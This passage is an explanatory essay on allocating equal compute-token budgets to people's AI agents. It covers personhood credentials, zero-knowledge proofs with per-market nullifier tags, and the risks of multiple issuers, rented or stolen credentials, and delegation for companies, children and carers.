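Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part. But someone could then get a credential from each of three issuers and open three accounts. That is a reasonable compromise for a social network, where three fake accounts do far less harm than 100, but it is much harder to accept in a market meant to give people equal budgets.

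Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants each collect three budgets. There are then 1,200 budgets instead of 1,000, so the other 900 participants can each buy about 17% less than they could if everyone had one budget, and the 100 can each buy two and a half times as much.

Issuers that rely on the same identity card could privately check whether someone has already used it with another issuer. An organiser could also accept issuers that can't have many members in common, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Without one of these arrangements, a token market should probably accept only one issuer and provide a slower manual process for people who can't or won't use it.

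### How an agent proves that it acts for someone

Tomašev and colleagues list verifiable credentials among the infrastructure that agent markets need. Adler and colleagues describe cryptographic tools that could let Ana's agent claim her budget without naming her:

1. Ana's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer checks that she is a new person and adds the public key to its list.
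2. When her agent joins the market, it supplies a *zero-knowledge proof* that its user has the secret key to one of the public keys on the list. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
3. The agent also supplies a one-time tag, known as a *nullifier*, and proves that it comes from the same secret key.
4. The market gives a budget to each new tag and refuses any tag it has seen before.

The tag is

$$t = H(s, m),$$

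where $s$ is Ana's secret key, $m$ is the name of the market, and $H$ is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Ana always gets the same tag in the same market, so she can't claim twice. In another market she gets a different tag, and the two organisers can't tell that both belong to her. She can still run ten agents, but they have to share one budget.

Ana shouldn't give the agent her secret key, because the agent could then use her credential anywhere. Instead, her phone can create the proof and the tag, and authorise the agent to spend only this market's tokens, and only until a certain date. In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, a tool that links agents to verified people.

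If the market runs every week, the organiser can include the date in the tag. Ana then gets one new budget a week, and nobody can connect this week's report to last week's. But she can't save tokens from one week to the next, and the organiser can't ban her for more than a week. Karma and other systems that let people save tokens need a permanent tag, which also stops people from resetting a low balance by leaving and rejoining. But a permanent tag lets the organiser build a record of what the person behind it wants. If only one person in the market needs a particular medical dataset, that record may be enough to identify them.

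Lost phones are another weak point. If Ana reports her key as lost and gets a new one, she also gets a new tag and perhaps a second budget. The organiser could remove the reward for pretending by making replacement credentials valid only from the next round, though this would inconvenience people who really had lost a phone.

This shows only that a person on the list authorised the agent, not that the agent is loyal or understands what Ana wants.

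### Rented and stolen identities

Suppose Cara has no use for compute and rents her credential to Ana for $5 a week. Cara is a real person who has registered once, so every check succeeds. Renting out the credential has the same effect as selling her tokens, but a ban on transfers can't prevent it.

Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass checks for bots and then hand over the accounts. An underground market for registering ordinary accounts already exists, and they cite an estimate that it was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

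Credentials still make cheating much harder. Ana can create 100 identities for free without them, but with credentials she has to find and pay 100 real people, any of whom could report her.

Repeated checks help against outright sales of credentials. World ID's video-call service, for example, compares a picture from the person's original scan with a new picture from their device and with the video that other people see, according to Forsal.pl's *World ID cyfrowy dowód na potwierdzenie, że po drugiej stronie jest człowiek*. A token market could require a similar check every few months. Someone who had bought Cara's credential and lost touch with her would fail it. But if Cara is renting out her credential, she can take the check herself and let Ana's agent keep using it.

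The rent depends mainly on what Cara gives up. If her budget would otherwise go unused, almost any payment is worth accepting. The organiser could raise the rent by giving people without agents something useful to spend their tokens on. If Cara's budget got her $10 worth of services each week, she wouldn't rent it out for $5.

Theft is easier to notice for people who take part. If a thief has already claimed Cara's budget, the market will reject her own agent because it has seen her tag before. If she never tries to join, she may not find out. Credentials that expire after a few months limit the loss in both cases and stop relatives from using a dead person's budget for years.

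### Companies, children and carers

Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, so a company can't get a personhood credential. If each company had its own budget, Ana could get ten extra budgets by registering ten companies. The organiser could instead let employees assign part of their own budgets to their employer. This keeps the total at one budget per person, but an employer could pressure staff to contribute. In a market where most demand comes from firms, the organiser would do better to set aside a pool for organisations and divide it by other rules.

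Children count as people, but Forsal.pl reports that World ID is open only to adults. A market that relied on it would give a couple with two children the same total budget as a couple with none. Birth records could support a credential for each child, managed by a parent. A child with separated parents would have only one credential, so the parents couldn't both claim a budget for the same child. But nobody could easily check whether the parent spent the child's budget on the child.

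The organiser also can't distinguish a woman who manages an agent for her elderly father from someone who rents his identity. One solution is to let people openly name a representative, who must submit a separate report for each person and can act for only a few people without a court order or similar proof. This would mean some extra paperwork for carers, but an identity farm would need many more accomplices. The organiser still couldn't tell whether the father's share of the compute was being used for him.
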